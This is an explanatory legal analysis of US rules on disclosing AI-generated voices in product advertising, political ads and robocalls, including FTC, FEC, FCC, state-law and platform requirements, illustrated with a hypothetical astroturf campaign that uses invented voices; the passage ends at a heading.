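The FTC took its first public enforcement step under the Rule on December 22, 2025, when it sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. In the published template, the FTC told recipients to stop any prohibited conduct and to explain within five business days what they were doing about it, but did not formally accuse them of violations.

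The first settlement came in April 2026 with TruHeight, which sold supplements that supposedly made children and teenagers taller. The FTC accused the company of posting several thousand five-star customer reviews written by its employees. Truth in Advertising's *Ad or Not* quotes one in which a supposed parent was thrilled that a 13-year-old daughter had grown an inch. The company also allegedly used fake, bot-run profiles to post software-generated comments on its Facebook and Instagram pages. TruHeight and its owners agreed to a $4 million judgment, part of which the FTC suspended because they could not pay it all. The FTC has since made the order final.

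In May 2026, the Justice Department and Illinois sued Premium Home Service, which allegedly posed as a chain of local repair businesses but employed no technicians. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* describes allegations that the owner, employees and relatives wrote five-star reviews, and that the business bought others and attached photographs of real people to make them look genuine. The government is seeking civil penalties under the Consumer Reviews Rule.

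Both cases concern written reviews and comments. TruHeight's bots come closest to invented voices because they posed as separate people who supported the product. The Rule's ban on presenting invented people as real testimonialists would also apply if the company had given the bots voices, but no public case under the Rule appears to have tested this.

### Why an AI label does not cure a fake customer

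An advertiser that uses an AI-generated voice for a made-up customer has to disclose that the customer does not exist, because listeners told only that the voice is AI-generated can still believe that the words come from a real customer.

The FTC is generally sceptical of disclaimers that don't change an ad's main impression. When it tested testimonials labelled "Results not typical", people still took the results to be typical. It also considers a review deceptive if the manufacturer paid for it on condition that it was positive, even if the reviewer discloses the payment. An AI label on a fake customer has the same weakness, because it only concerns how the company made the recording and doesn't correct the impression that a customer had the claimed experience.

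An advertiser that discloses "These are not real customers" must still be able to support the claims the voices make. It can't use an endorser to make a claim it could not lawfully make itself. If two voices describe a supplement curing their insomnia, the company needs competent scientific evidence that the supplement works, whether the voices are real or invented. The FTC does not accept customers' stories as that evidence.

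### New York and California compared

Two states have added a separate duty to label AI-made people in advertisements. New York's law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), took effect on June 9, 2026. California's governor signed SB 1050 on September 16, 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1050* (2026), sets no start date, so the law takes effect on the state's usual date, January 1, 2027.

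Both laws use the term "synthetic performer" for an AI-made figure that seems human but is not an identifiable person. Their definitions differ, and the difference determines how each law applies to invented voices.

| Clause | New York, General Business Law 396-b | California, SB 1050 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must disclose | Anyone in the business of dealing in property or services who produces or creates the ad for a commercial purpose | Any person who creates the ad and causes its publication |
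| Ads covered | Ads for property or services, in any medium, with the exceptions below | Audio, video and other messages meant to induce, or reasonably expected to induce, a purchase of goods or services |
| Synthetic performer | An asset made with generative AI or a software algorithm, intended to seem like a human's visual or audiovisual performance | A figure, voice or representation made at least partly with generative AI that realistically seems like a human's performance, including an audio one |
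| Prominence | No requirement | The performer must demonstrate the product in the foreground, voice the narration or sales message, or illustrate or react to it |
| Knowledge | Actual knowledge that the ad contains a synthetic performer | No requirement in the section |
| Wording | Any conspicuous disclosure | Close to "this performance features a synthetic performer" or "no human performer is depicted" |
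| Audio-only ads | Exempt | Covered |
| Other exemptions | Ads for films, games and similar works that use the performer consistently; AI used only for translation | The same, plus other accessibility features |
| Broadcasters and platforms | Exempt | Must stop running an ad after receiving a court order against it |
| Penalties | $1,000 for the first violation, $5,000 for each later one | Remedies under the state's false advertising and unfair competition laws |

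New York's synthetic performer law does not cover podcast or radio testimonials, because it defines a synthetic performer in visual terms and also exempts audio-only ads. It is less clear whether the law covers a video ad in which an invented voice speaks over footage of a kitchen. The ad is not audio-only, but viewers never see the performer, so the voice may not count as an "audiovisual and/or visual performance". Neumann (2026) notes in *New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law* that several of the law's provisions remain open to interpretation.

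California's law defines prominence to include off-camera narration, so an invented voice that delivers the sales message needs a label even if the ad shows only a bottle of pills. A second voice that only reacts to the message also needs a label.

Penalties also differ between New York and California. In New York, an advertiser that ran forty unlabelled video ads would owe $196,000 if each were a separate violation ($1,000 for the first and $5,000 for each of the other 39). McDermott's *New York's synthetic performer disclosure law* notes that the law gives private citizens no express right to sue, which probably leaves enforcement to the attorney general. In California, false advertising is a misdemeanour with a maximum penalty of six months in jail, a $2,500 fine or both, according to a California Legislature analysis. Jablon and Malouf (2026), in *New York Started It. California Looks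 To Be Next*, expect the link to unfair competition law to give private litigants a broader and more familiar way to sue. But a private plaintiff must have lost money or property, so someone who heard the ad and bought nothing could not bring that claim.

Neither law makes its label a defence to a charge of deception. SB 1050 expressly preserves California's existing false advertising rules, and New York's law leaves people's other legal rights unchanged.

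Neither law applies to clones of identifiable people, because a synthetic performer is by definition not recognisable as a real person. California addressed clones in a separate bill, SB 1111. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation End of Session Check In* reports that the bill extends the state's right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity, to realistic computer-made copies of a person's voice or likeness. The bill also applies the state's false impersonation laws to some uses of those copies.

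### Who wants these labels, and who doesn't?

SAG-AFTRA, the union for American screen actors and other performers, sponsored California's bill. State Senator Angelique Ashby, who wrote it, argued that undisclosed synthetic performers deceive consumers and threaten the state's entertainment workers, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1050* (2026). The committee's main example was Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress" that had already appeared in several advertisements. SAG-AFTRA objected that the software used to create Norwood had been trained on countless performers' work without permission or payment.

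A label doesn't pay those performers, but it could still protect jobs, whether or not it protects consumers. Experiments with political ads have mostly found that AI disclaimers hurt the advertiser's reputation. If product ads work the same way, a compulsory label gives companies a reason to hire a human voice actor instead.

In June 2026, business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce and the Motion Picture Association said they opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it. Amendments that month had already made the disclosure less prescriptive and extended the bill to audio ads. The June version covered any synthetic performer in an ad, but lawmakers limited it to prominent ones before passing it.

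The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, wanted a narrower law that would require an AI label only on ads that look like genuine testimonials or professional endorsements. In *California's Senate Bill 1050 takes a narrower approach* (2026), it compares synthetic performers with human actors. California does not require every ad to say that it uses actors. Advertisers add "actor portrayal" when viewers might otherwise think they are seeing real customers or clients.

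That proposal targets the deception better. An invented narrator who reads out the price of a mattress doesn't mislead anyone about whether a customer liked the mattress. Labelling every such narrator would also make labels so common that people might stop noticing them, even on fake testimonials, where they matter.

The broad law, however, is easier to enforce. A prosecutor has to show that an AI voice delivered the sales message and that the ad had no adequate label, but doesn't have to prove that listeners took the speaker for a customer. A narrow law would require that proof, and it would mostly cover testimonials that the FTC can already pursue. It would also do less for voice actors, who earn money from ordinary narration as well as testimonials.

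Both versions would require the advertiser to disclose that the performer is synthetic. For a testimonial, "not a real customer" would be closer to what a listener needs to know than either of California's suggested phrases. The state could also require that wording, within the constitutional limits on compelled speech.

### Two invented customers praise a supplement

Suppose an agency makes a 40-second clip to run on podcasts for a company that sells a sleep supplement. An invented woman says she has slept through every night since her second week on the capsules. An invented man replies, "Same here, and I'd tried everything." The clip ends with the product's name and a discount code. Four versions of this clip show how the laws differ, assuming California's is in force.

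| Version of the clip | FTC law | New York | California, SB 1050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | Violation | No label needed | Violation |
| "This performance features synthetic performers" | Probably still a violation | No label needed | Label satisfied |
| "No human performer is depicted, and these are not real customers" | Fake-customer problem solved, but the sleep claim needs scientific evidence | No label needed | Label satisfied |
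| Two real customers' words, with "Customers' own words, performed by synthetic voices" | Lawful if the stories are true, the sleep claim has scientific evidence and any unexpected payment is disclosed | No label needed | Label probably satisfied |

The company's best defence to the first version would be that the conversation is an obvious dramatization, like the two shoppers discussing detergent. Listeners can tell from the discount code that they are hearing an ad, but not that the customers are imaginary, because real customers often appear in ads. If the FTC showed that listeners were likely to believe the customers were real, the clip would be deceptive under section 5, and the agency that created it would have broken the Consumer Review Rule. The company would have broken the Rule too if it knew or should have known that the customers did not exist.

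The second version meets California's requirement word for word but can still break federal law. The woman claims weeks of good sleep, and a listener could reasonably think someone had experienced them. The FTC would have to show what listeners understood, because the label might persuade some of them that the whole scene is fictional.

In the fourth version, the customers are real but do not speak in the ad. The Guides call for actual consumers in both the audio and the video, or a clear disclosure that the people in the ad are not consumers, which is why the label mentions both the words and the voices. The company must also avoid voices that misrepresent a customer in a way that matters. For example, older listeners who heard a 25-year-old's story in a 70-year-old's voice might conclude that the capsules work for people their age. If the two customers slept far better than most users do,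 the clip should also disclose what users can generally expect.

An invented doctor would be worse for the company than the invented man, because the Guides require an endorser presented as an expert to have the relevant expertise. California considered a special label for AI-made health professionals in health advertising, but lawmakers held the bill in committee in August 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 1146* (2026).

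New York law would require a label if the company released the same clip as a video with two AI-generated faces.

### Where endorsement law stops

The Guides cover endorsements of products, the Consumer Review Rule covers testimonials about products, services or businesses, and both state laws cover commercial advertising, so none of them is written for issue campaigns. If the retired bus driver in the drinks group's campaign praised a brand of lemonade, he would be an endorser under the Guides, and the Rule would forbid the group's agency from inventing him. When he opposes a bottle deposit, he is not recommending anything a listener can buy.

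When the FTC revised the Guides, it acknowledged that its jurisdiction is limited to commercial speech. It was responding to a request to ban fake social media followers outright, and it said its authority does not cover people who buy followers for vanity or other non-commercial reasons. A sponsor can't avoid the rules just by adding a political remark to a sales pitch, but the FTC normally has no jurisdiction over a message that discusses a bill and promotes no product.

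Some cases in between are uncertain because the Guides count a company or an entire industry as a "product". If an invented nurse told listeners that drinks companies run the best recycling schemes in the country, the FTC could argue that she was promoting the industry to its customers. The group would reply that she was contributing to a debate about legislation. The outcome would probably depend on what else the recording said, who paid to spread it and whether it encouraged anyone to buy drinks.

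The FTC's power also depends on what kind of organisation is speaking. The FTC Act covers corporations that operate for their own profit or that of their members, which leaves out most genuine charities. But registering as a nonprofit isn't enough to avoid the Act. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court held that the FTC had jurisdiction over a nonprofit association of dentists because it provided substantial economic benefits to its for-profit members. A drinks-industry association could be covered for the same reason if it advertised its members' products with invented customers.

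The FTC might not have jurisdiction over a recycling charity that used the voices of invented customers to sell reusable bottles, but it would have jurisdiction over a for-profit agency that created the testimonials. California's law applies to any "person", so the charity would still have to label the voices when selling bottles, though not when asking people to support the bottle bill.

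## What must political advertisers disclose under US election law?

Federal election law requires many political ads to name their sponsor, but it doesn't require any ad to disclose that a voice is AI-generated. Most states now have laws on AI in campaigns. Legislators wrote most of these to stop fake recordings of real candidates, so they usually don't cover invented supporters, such as a fictional retired bus driver.

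### Which ads must name their sponsor?

A federal statute, 52 U.S.C. 30120, requires the "paid for by" statement, known as a disclaimer. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign-finance law, sets out the details in 11 CFR 110.11 (eCFR's *Communications; advertising; disclaimers*). Political committees, roughly groups whose main purpose is to influence federal elections, must put a disclaimer in all their public communications. Everyone else needs one only for express advocacy, requests for campaign contributions, and "electioneering communications". The last category covers broadcast, cable or satellite ads that refer to a federal candidate within 60 days of a general election or 30 days of a primary and can reach a large part of the relevant electorate.

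According to the FEC's guide for campaigns, *Advertising and disclaimers*, public communications include broadcasts, newspaper ads, mass mailings, more than 500 substantially similar phone calls within 30 days, and online messages that someone has paid to place or promote on another person's website or app.

Suppose the bottle deposit becomes a federal bill, and its sponsor, a fictional Senator Lee, faces re-election in six weeks. The drinks group is not a political committee. Whether its messages need a federal disclaimer depends on their wording and how the group distributes them.

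| Message | Federal election disclaimer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Radio spot: "Vote against Senator Lee" | Yes | Express advocacy |
| Radio spot: "Tell Senator Lee to drop the bottle bill" | Yes | A broadcast that names a candidate shortly before the election |
| Paid podcast ad: "Vote against Senator Lee" | Yes | Express advocacy in a paid online ad |
| Paid podcast ad: "Tell Senator Lee to drop the bottle bill" | No | No express advocacy, and a podcast is not a broadcast |
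| Clips on forty free accounts: "Vote against Senator Lee" | No | Nobody paid to place or promote them |
| Radio spot: "Bottle deposits hurt small shops" | No | No candidate |

Posts from free accounts are the largest disclosure gap for astroturfing. The regulation's test is whether anyone paid to place the message on the website or app, regardless of how much a group paid its agency and a speech company. The group might have to report its spending to the FEC, but listeners would not hear about that in the message.

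In *Internet Communications* (2006), the FEC reasoned that most people who want to communicate online can afford to, and that the expense of paid advertising sets it apart from other uses of the internet. That made sense when forty unpaid posts probably came from about forty people, but it makes less sense now that one sponsor can produce forty AI-generated voices for a few dollars and upload them for free.

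FEC rules treat calls as substantially similar if they share a template and vary only in details such as the recipient's name. Calls by a voice agent that composes each conversation anew from a list of positions may not fit that description, even though they all have the same sponsor and purpose.

### What the listener hears

In a candidate's own radio ad, the candidate must give his or her name and approve the message aloud. An outside group's ad must name the group, give its address, telephone number or website, and state that no candidate authorised the message and that the group "is responsible for the content of this advertising". The regulation doesn't address whether an AI voice may speak any of these lines.

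An audio-only internet ad must include the disclaimer in the audio itself, so a link beside a podcast player isn't enough. The ad doesn't need the candidate's spoken approval or the "is responsible" line. The FEC requires a disclaimer to be clear and hard to overlook, but doesn't specify when it must play in an audio ad or require it to be repeated.

These statements can take up more than a third of a 30-second radio spot. If the drinks group called itself Fair Drinks, its disclaimer could read: "Paid for by Fair Drinks, fairdrinks dot org, and not authorized by any candidate or candidate's committee. Fair Drinks is responsible for the content of this advertising." At 150 words a minute, those 27 words take about 11 seconds to say.

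Even when an ad names its sponsor, the listener may not learn who is behind it. "Fair Drinks" could be a shopkeepers' association or a front for three bottling companies. Issue One, which campaigns for stricter rules on political money, complains in *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months* that wealthy interests can spend millions through groups that hide their donors. But if all forty ads end with the same sponsor's name, listeners will find it harder to believe that forty people spoke up separately.

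### Why did the FEC decline to write an AI rule?

In July 2023, the advocacy group Public Citizen asked the FEC to make a rule clarifying that an existing ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" covers deliberately deceptive AI content. The agency received more than 2,000 comments. In September 2024 it voted three to one, with two abstentions, against making the rule, according to AAPC's *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*, and then approved a short statement of how it interprets current law.

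The FEC's *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024) describes the ban on such misrepresentation as "technology neutral". Using a cloned voice for the prohibited kind of fraud is as illegal as using a forged signature. The statement does not bind the FEC or anyone else.

The prohibition on fraud is narrow. Candidates and their agents may not falsely claim to speak for another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. Nobody may raise money by falsely claiming to speak for a candidate or party.

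Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign shared AI-generated images of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, the former government infectious-disease expert. Public Citizen wanted the FEC to treat such deepfakes as fraudulent misrepresentation. The Republican National Committee replied that the law prohibits impersonation, not deception in general, and that the DeSantis campaign had never claimed to speak for Trump. The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* notes that the FEC's statement doesn't settle the question.

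Sean Cooksey, the FEC's Republican chairman at the time, argued that Congress had not given the agency power to ban false AI content in ads. He also preferred to decide cases one at a time because the technology was new. Ellen Weintraub, the Democratic vice chair, accepted that the statute was limited but thought the FEC could have clarified what counts as misrepresentation and whether a disclaimer makes a difference.

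Using the bus driver would be lawful on either side's reading, because he claims to speak only for himself. The ban would apply if a rival campaign invented a "Daniels volunteer" who phoned voters and insulted them, or if anyone invented one who asked for donations. If an independent group invented the rude volunteer and never asked for money, neither part of the ban would apply.

### An election without a working regulator

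The FEC could not enforce even these rules during the 2026 midterms. It needs four commissioners to open investigations, issue advisory opinions or impose penalties, and it had only two. Greenwood (2026) reports in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* that the commission had lacked a quorum for 19 months and had more than 300 enforcement matters waiting. About a third of them were close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties.

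The Senate was due to vote on two Republican nominees on the evening of December 7, 2026. If confirmed, they would give the FEC four members, two from each party. Since enforcement takes four votes, any one commissioner could then block a case. The agency has also lost many experienced staff.

### What do the state AI laws cover?

By July 2026, 31 states had laws on AI-generated election content, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) has the most detailed comparison, covering the 26 laws that states enacted from 2019 to 2025. The counts below use the main penalty it lists for each law.

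| Feature | Common rule | Variations | Effect on the invented bus driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Realistic media that deceptively depicts a real candidate | A few laws cover AI content in political ads more broadly | Usually outside the law |
| Time window | 90 days before an election or nominating convention (11 laws) | No window (10); the others include 30 days in Texas and 120 days before to 60 days after an election in California | Recordings released in spring may escape |
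| Medium | Images, video and audio | Texas's 2019 law covers only video | Audio usually qualifies |
| Remedy | A lawsuit by the candidate or person depicted (9 laws) | Criminal penalties (8); civil penalties (6); none listed (3) | No depicted person exists to sue |

Most of the 31 states let a campaign publish the recording if it adds a label. Maryland, Minnesota and Texas ban certain deceptive deepfakes even when they are labeled. MultiState lists Oregon with them, but a Montana Legislature memo and Gueorguieva and colleagues classify Oregon's law as a disclosure requirement. Penalties range from none to a maximum of five years in prison in Mississippi. Most laws exempt satire and news reporting. Courts have blocked laws in California and Hawaii on free-speech grounds.

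Short summaries can make these laws seem broader than they are. The Montana memo describes Oregon's law as requiring a disclaimer on campaign ads that use synthetic media. But the law's definition, which Gueorguieva and colleagues quote, compares the impression a recording gives with the one people would have had from the "unaltered, original version". A cloned senator can have an original version, such as a real speech that someone has altered, but the bus driver has none.

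State AI labeling laws may not apply to federal campaigns. According to the FEC's guide, ads that concern only federal candidates and elections need not follow state disclaimer laws. A Senate campaign could argue that this also exempts it from a state's AI labeling law.

### Four states where an invented voice might need a label

New York's definition is unusually broad. It covers AI-made representations of "speech or conduct" that seem real but show something that did not happen, whether or not the speaker is a candidate. A recording of an invented pensioner describing his bills could fit. The law applies to political communications but doesn't define that term, as Mondaq's *NY Law Amended to Restrict AI Deceptive Practices in Elections* points out.

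Enforcement in New York is much narrower. Candidates can sue when their own voice or likeness appears in unlabelled media. City & State (2026) reported that Bruce Blakeman, a candidate for governor, posted a video in May 2026 with an AI imitation of Governor Kathy Hochul's voice and no disclaimer. That video imitated a real person who had a reason to object, but the pensioner's recording might break the same law without giving any candidate grounds to sue.

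California's AB 2355 requires political committees to label ads with the sentence "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence." In April 2026, the state's Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC) proposed a rule interpreting the law, *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure* (2026). The proposal covers altered media that shows a person saying something they did not say or "contains a realistic depiction of something that did not occur". It excludes ads that use AI only for spelling, grammar or word suggestions, provided the software generates no human likeness or voice.

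An invented nurse who recalls a conversation with her patients is a realistic depiction of something that did not occur. The quoted words are an interpretation of the law's provision on altered media, but an entirely generated voice seems an even clearer case for a label that begins "Ad generated".

Wisconsin's law is broader than most. Gueorguieva and colleagues report that it covers messages about political or social issues that aim to influence an election, whether or not they are deceptive. The penalty is up to $1,000 per violation and can apply even if no depicted candidate sues.

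Tennessee's legislature passed a bill in 2026 that would require a disclaimer on political ads made wholly or partly with generative AI, according to State and Federal Communications (2026). As described, the bill would cover both invented narrators and invented supporters.

### Ballot measures

If the drinks group faced a public vote on bottle deposits instead of a bill, federal disclaimer law would hardly apply, because it concerns candidates for federal office and the United States holds no national referendums. State campaign-finance laws generally require ballot-measure ads to name their sponsors, but many of the AI laws apply only to depictions of candidates, and a ballot measure has no candidates.

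Florida's law covers AI content intended to deceive voters about a ballot issue, but only if the content appears to show a real person doing something that never happened. A fake recording of the state's environment secretary condemning a bottle-deposit measure could need a label, but one of an invented pensioner would not, unless "real person" includes anyone who merely seems real.

California's law, AB 2355, fits this case better because the state defines political committees to include groups that campaign on ballot measures. The drinks group's committee would have to label its AI voices and name its largest funders. If the same proposal were before the legislature instead of on the ballot, AB 2355 would probably not apply.

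### How much of an ad does an AI label take up?

New York has one of the most specific audio rules. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, anyone who distributes a radio ad or automated call that they actually know is materially deceptive must include the clearly spoken statement "This audio has been manipulated." The statement must play at the beginning and end, and at least every two minutes if the audio is longer than two minutes. It must be in the same language as the rest of the message.

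At 150 words a minute, the five-word sentence takes two seconds. In a 30-second spot:

2 announcements × 2 seconds = 4 seconds

4 ÷ 30 ≈ 13% of the spot

The advertiser could otherwise use those four seconds for about ten words of argument. A 30-minute podcast episode would need 16 announcements, which would take 32 seconds, or less than 2% of its length. The announcements thus take up a larger share of a short ad, though hearing the sentence 16 times might irritate podcast listeners more than the lost seconds suggest.

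Other states may copy this timing, because Public Citizen's *Model State Law on Deceptive and Fraudulent Deepfakes in Election Communications*, a template for legislators, contains the same rule. The timing helps people who tune in late, but the word "manipulated" is less helpful because it suggests that someone altered a genuine recording. A listener might conclude that a real bus driver's words had been edited.

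Broadcasters may have to speak the disclosure themselves. The law firm Lerman Senter advised stations in 2024 that New York makes them responsible for it regardless of who created the ad. The state's broadcasters worried about conflicts with federal regulations. Federal law forbids stations to censor a candidate's own ads, so they have little room to reject or rewrite one.

### Radio spots and podcast ads follow different rules

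When someone pays a station to broadcast a message, section 317 of the Communications Act requires the station to announce who paid. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) applies this rule to both commercial and political messages. For political material and material on controversial public issues, the announcement must give the sponsor's true identity, which the station must use reasonable diligence to determine. If the sponsor is an organisation, the station must also keep a list of its leaders for the public to inspect.

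FCC rules require the spot "Bottle deposits hurt small shops" to name its sponsor on the radio, even though FEC rules don't. If the sponsor buys time for the same recording on a podcast, neither set of rules requires its name, because the FCC's rule doesn't cover podcasts and the FEC's covers this kind of ad only if a political committee pays for it. The same gap exists on streaming services, but a broadcast radio station that also streams its programmes must still make the announcement on air.

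In July 2024 the FCC proposed a rule, which it has not adopted, that would have required broadcasters, cable operators and satellite providers to ask political advertisers whether their ads contained AI-generated content and to disclose on air any that did. The proposal covered issue ads as well as candidate ads. Its draft definition included AI-generated voices that sound human, so all forty of the drinks group's recordings would have needed a label if a station had aired them.

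The FCC never adopted the proposed rule. Brendan Carr, who had voted against it, became chairman in January 2025, and Wiley's guide *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* found in June 2026 that federal law still did not regulate AI deepfakes in political ads. Even if the FCC had adopted the rule, a sponsor could have avoided it by advertising on podcasts.

The advertising industry has tried to fill part of the online gap with a purple "Political Ad" icon. *Before the Ad Runs*, by Sridhar, explains that clicking the icon brings up the sponsor's details. The scheme covers digital ads for and against candidates in federal and statewide elections, so it doesn't cover a bottle-deposit ad that mentions no candidate. An icon is also much less useful to someone listening to a podcast while driving than to someone looking at a phone screen.

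### Google and Meta go further than most states

Google requires election advertisers to disclose synthetic content that "inauthentically depicts real or realistic-looking people or events", which includes depictions of people who don't exist. Advertising Law Updates' *Google Updates Policies on Political Advertising Including AI-Generated Content* describes a 2024 change under which Google adds the label itself in some formats, including ads that play during YouTube videos. In other formats the advertiser must add it, and one of Google's sample disclosures reads "This audio was computer generated". In the United States, the policy applies to ads about candidates, officeholders, parties and state ballot measures, but not to every ad about a bill.

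Meta's policy, which it announced in November 2023, covers more issue campaigns. Advertisers must disclose realistic AI-made images, video or audio in ads about elections, politics or social issues, including depictions of people who don't exist. Meta's list of social issues includes environmental politics, so a paid Facebook ad with the invented bus driver would probably need a disclosure even if no vote was approaching. Gueorguieva and colleagues note that Meta also keeps these ads in a public archive, which researchers could use to find several invented speakers with the same sponsor.

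Both policies rely heavily on advertisers to disclose their use of AI. They also apply only to paid ads, so a sponsor that uploads its clips as ordinary posts avoids both the policies and the FEC's disclaimer. Platforms can change their policies without a vote, and misled voters have no right to enforce them.

### Have the state laws changed what campaigns do?

Gueorguieva and colleagues collected material from the campaigns of 12,977 candidates for federal, state and local office between 2023 and 2025. They ran detection software on text from websites, emails and posts on X, and on images, mostly from X. The software flagged 7.6% of nearly 30,000 text samples and 6.1% of about 104,600 images.

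AI use in state legislative campaigns appears to have grown between 2023 and 2025. On a scale from 0 (no detectable AI content) to 1 (only AI content), the average score rose from 0.024 to 0.089 for state senate candidates and from 0.055 to 0.076 for state house candidates. Incumbents scored about 20% lower than challengers.

Disclosure was rare. The researchers searched the websites and found only one statement that the content included AI-generated material. They then examined 505 posts on X with images that the software had flagged, and found no disclosures.

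The image results are uncertain. When the researchers tested their image detector on 170 AI images and 170 others, it wrongly flagged about 18 of the others, or roughly 10%. If it made mistakes that often on campaign photographs, false alarms could account for the entire 6.1%. Some of the 505 unlabelled images may therefore have been genuine photographs, and others may have been harmless AI illustrations that no law required anyone to label. The text figures are more reliable, because independent tests have found that the text detector rarely flags human writing.

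A simple comparison found slightly more AI content in states with AI election laws, but other differences between the states could easily explain this. The researchers therefore also compared candidates within the same state before and after its law took effect, adjusting for year-to-year national changes. Across all offices, they found no association between the laws and AI use (estimate −0.018 on their transformed scale, 95% confidence interval −0.059 to 0.023).

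Federal candidates were the exception, using modestly less AI content when a state law was in force (estimate −0.035, interval −0.064 to −0.005). State candidates, whom these laws bind most clearly, showed no detectable difference. This weakens the case that the laws caused the federal result, and the researchers also warn against interpreting it as cause and effect.

A disclosure law can also work without reducing AI use, because a campaign complies by adding a label. The near-total absence of labels is therefore more worrying than the weak association, though the study didn't assess which items the laws covered. It also didn't examine audio or video, so it can't show how often campaigns used invented voices or whether they labelled them.

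Spending records provide little more information. Gueorguieva and colleagues matched 129 candidates to reports of spending on AI tools. Only four had paid for tools that the researchers classed as able to generate images or graphics, a category that included the speech company ElevenLabs. A campaign that hires an agency may never see the agency's software bills. Washington State requires campaigns to report vendors and payments for ads that use synthetic media. The researchers want itemised reporting of AI spending to become more common.

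### Bills in Congress

In October 2026, Representative Shontel Brown of Ohio proposed a national label for simulated or altered audio and video of candidates. Her Securing Elections from AI Deception Act would require either the words "AI Disclaimer" or an "AI" symbol resembling the copyright mark. The NO FAKES Act, which has bipartisan support, would instead give people rights over digital copies of their voice and likeness. Brown's bill covers only candidates and the NO FAKES Act only real people, so neither would require a label on an invented speaker, such as a fictional bus driver. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on January 3, 2027.

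## What rules apply when an AI voice calls or talks with someone in the United States?

A campaign usually needs a person's consent before it calls their mobile phone with an AI voice, and it must begin the call by naming whoever is responsible for it. No federal rule requires the campaign to disclose that the voice is AI. The main law is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), which Congress passed to curb unwanted automated calls. The FCC implements it through more detailed rules. Unlike most state election laws, the Act applies to any artificial voice, including both an invented bus driver's and a cloned senator's.

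### When does a call need consent?

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), which appears in the U.S. Code as *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment*, restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" but defines neither term. In February 2024, the FCC ruled that AI voices are artificial "because a person is not speaking them". The ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls*, covers both voices that copy a real person and fully simulated voices.

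For mobile phones, the caller needs the person's prior express consent whatever the call is about, except in emergencies and a few exempted situations. If the call advertises or sells something, the FCC rules in eCFR's *Delivery restrictions* generally require written consent.

Landlines have looser rules. A noncommercial caller can use an artificial voice without consent up to three times in any 30 days. A commercial caller can do the same if it doesn't advertise or sell anything, so the drinks group could call landlines without settling whether opposing a bottle bill is a commercial purpose.

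Consent to calls can be informal. Since 1992 the FCC has generally treated people who give a caller their number as agreeing to calls at that number, unless they say otherwise. A woman who wrote her mobile number on a group's sign-up sheet in 2022 may therefore have consented to a call from its AI voice agent in 2026, even though nobody mentioned AI. She can withdraw her consent in any reasonable way, so the agent has to recognise "please don't ring me again" as a withdrawal of consent and not try to change her mind.

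| The drinks group's call about the bottle bill | Consent needed? | Must name the caller under FCC rules? | Must disclose AI under FCC rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person dials a mobile by hand and talks | No | No | Not applicable |
| A recording of an invented voice, to a mobile | Yes | Yes | No |
| A voice agent, to a mobile | Yes, under the FCC's ruling | Yes | No |
| A recording or voice agent, to a landline | No, for up to three calls in 30 days | Yes, and must offer an opt-out | No |
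| A voter phones a number answered by a voice agent | No | No | No |

The last row shows an easy way around the consent requirement. The TCPA covers only outgoing calls, so an advertiser could use a radio spot to invite listeners to call "a local shopkeeper" and connect them to an AI voice playing an invented one.

### What does the caller have to disclose?

Every artificial-voice message must begin by clearly identifying the business, person or other entity responsible for starting the call. A business must give its registered name. The caller must also give a telephone number during or after the message.

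An exempt call to a landline must offer an automated way to opt out, by speaking or pressing a key, within two seconds of identifying the caller. The caller must keep a do-not-call list and honour each request for five years. It must also give "the name of the individual caller", but the rules do not explain what a voice agent, such as one called Ashley, should say when no individual is calling.

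These requirements are a weak form of sponsor disclosure because, as in an election ad, the name given can be that of a front group such as Fair Drinks. After giving the name, the caller can begin the bus driver's story. The FCC's rules don't require the caller to disclose that the bus driver is invented, that thirty-nine other voices use scripts from the same brief, or that the call is meant to persuade.

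The FCC argued in its 2024 ruling that a consent requirement gives people either the right to avoid AI calls or "the knowledge that they should be cautious about them". The second claim is doubtful, because someone who agreed to calls years ago doesn't know which ones will use an AI voice. Six months later, the FCC acknowledged that its rules don't require callers to disclose what technology they are using.

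### What can an illegal call cost?

People who receive illegal calls can sue for $500 per violation, and a court can triple that if the caller acted wilfully or knowingly. Earlier estimates put the cost of 100,000 voice-agent calls at about $40,000. If all of them went to mobiles without consent and each counted as one violation, the potential damages would be:

100,000 × $500 = $50 million

100,000 × $1,500 = $150 million, if wilful

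Collecting such sums would take a successful class action against a sponsor that can be found and can afford to pay. Still, the risk probably deters established campaigns more than any labelling law does, and recipients don't have to prove that the call was deceptive.

The FCC can also impose fines. In 2020 Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman, two conservative hoaxers, sent a recorded call to tens of thousands of people in majority-Black areas. The call falsely warned that voting by mail could lead to arrest and debt collection, as ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) recounts. The speaker introduced herself as "Tamika Taylor", an invented character. In 2023 the FCC fined the two men about $5.1 million under the TCPA for making 1,141 calls to mobile phones without consent. The consent rule works against invented supporters because the FCC does not have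 to show that the caller imitated a real person.

### The fake Biden call in New Hampshire

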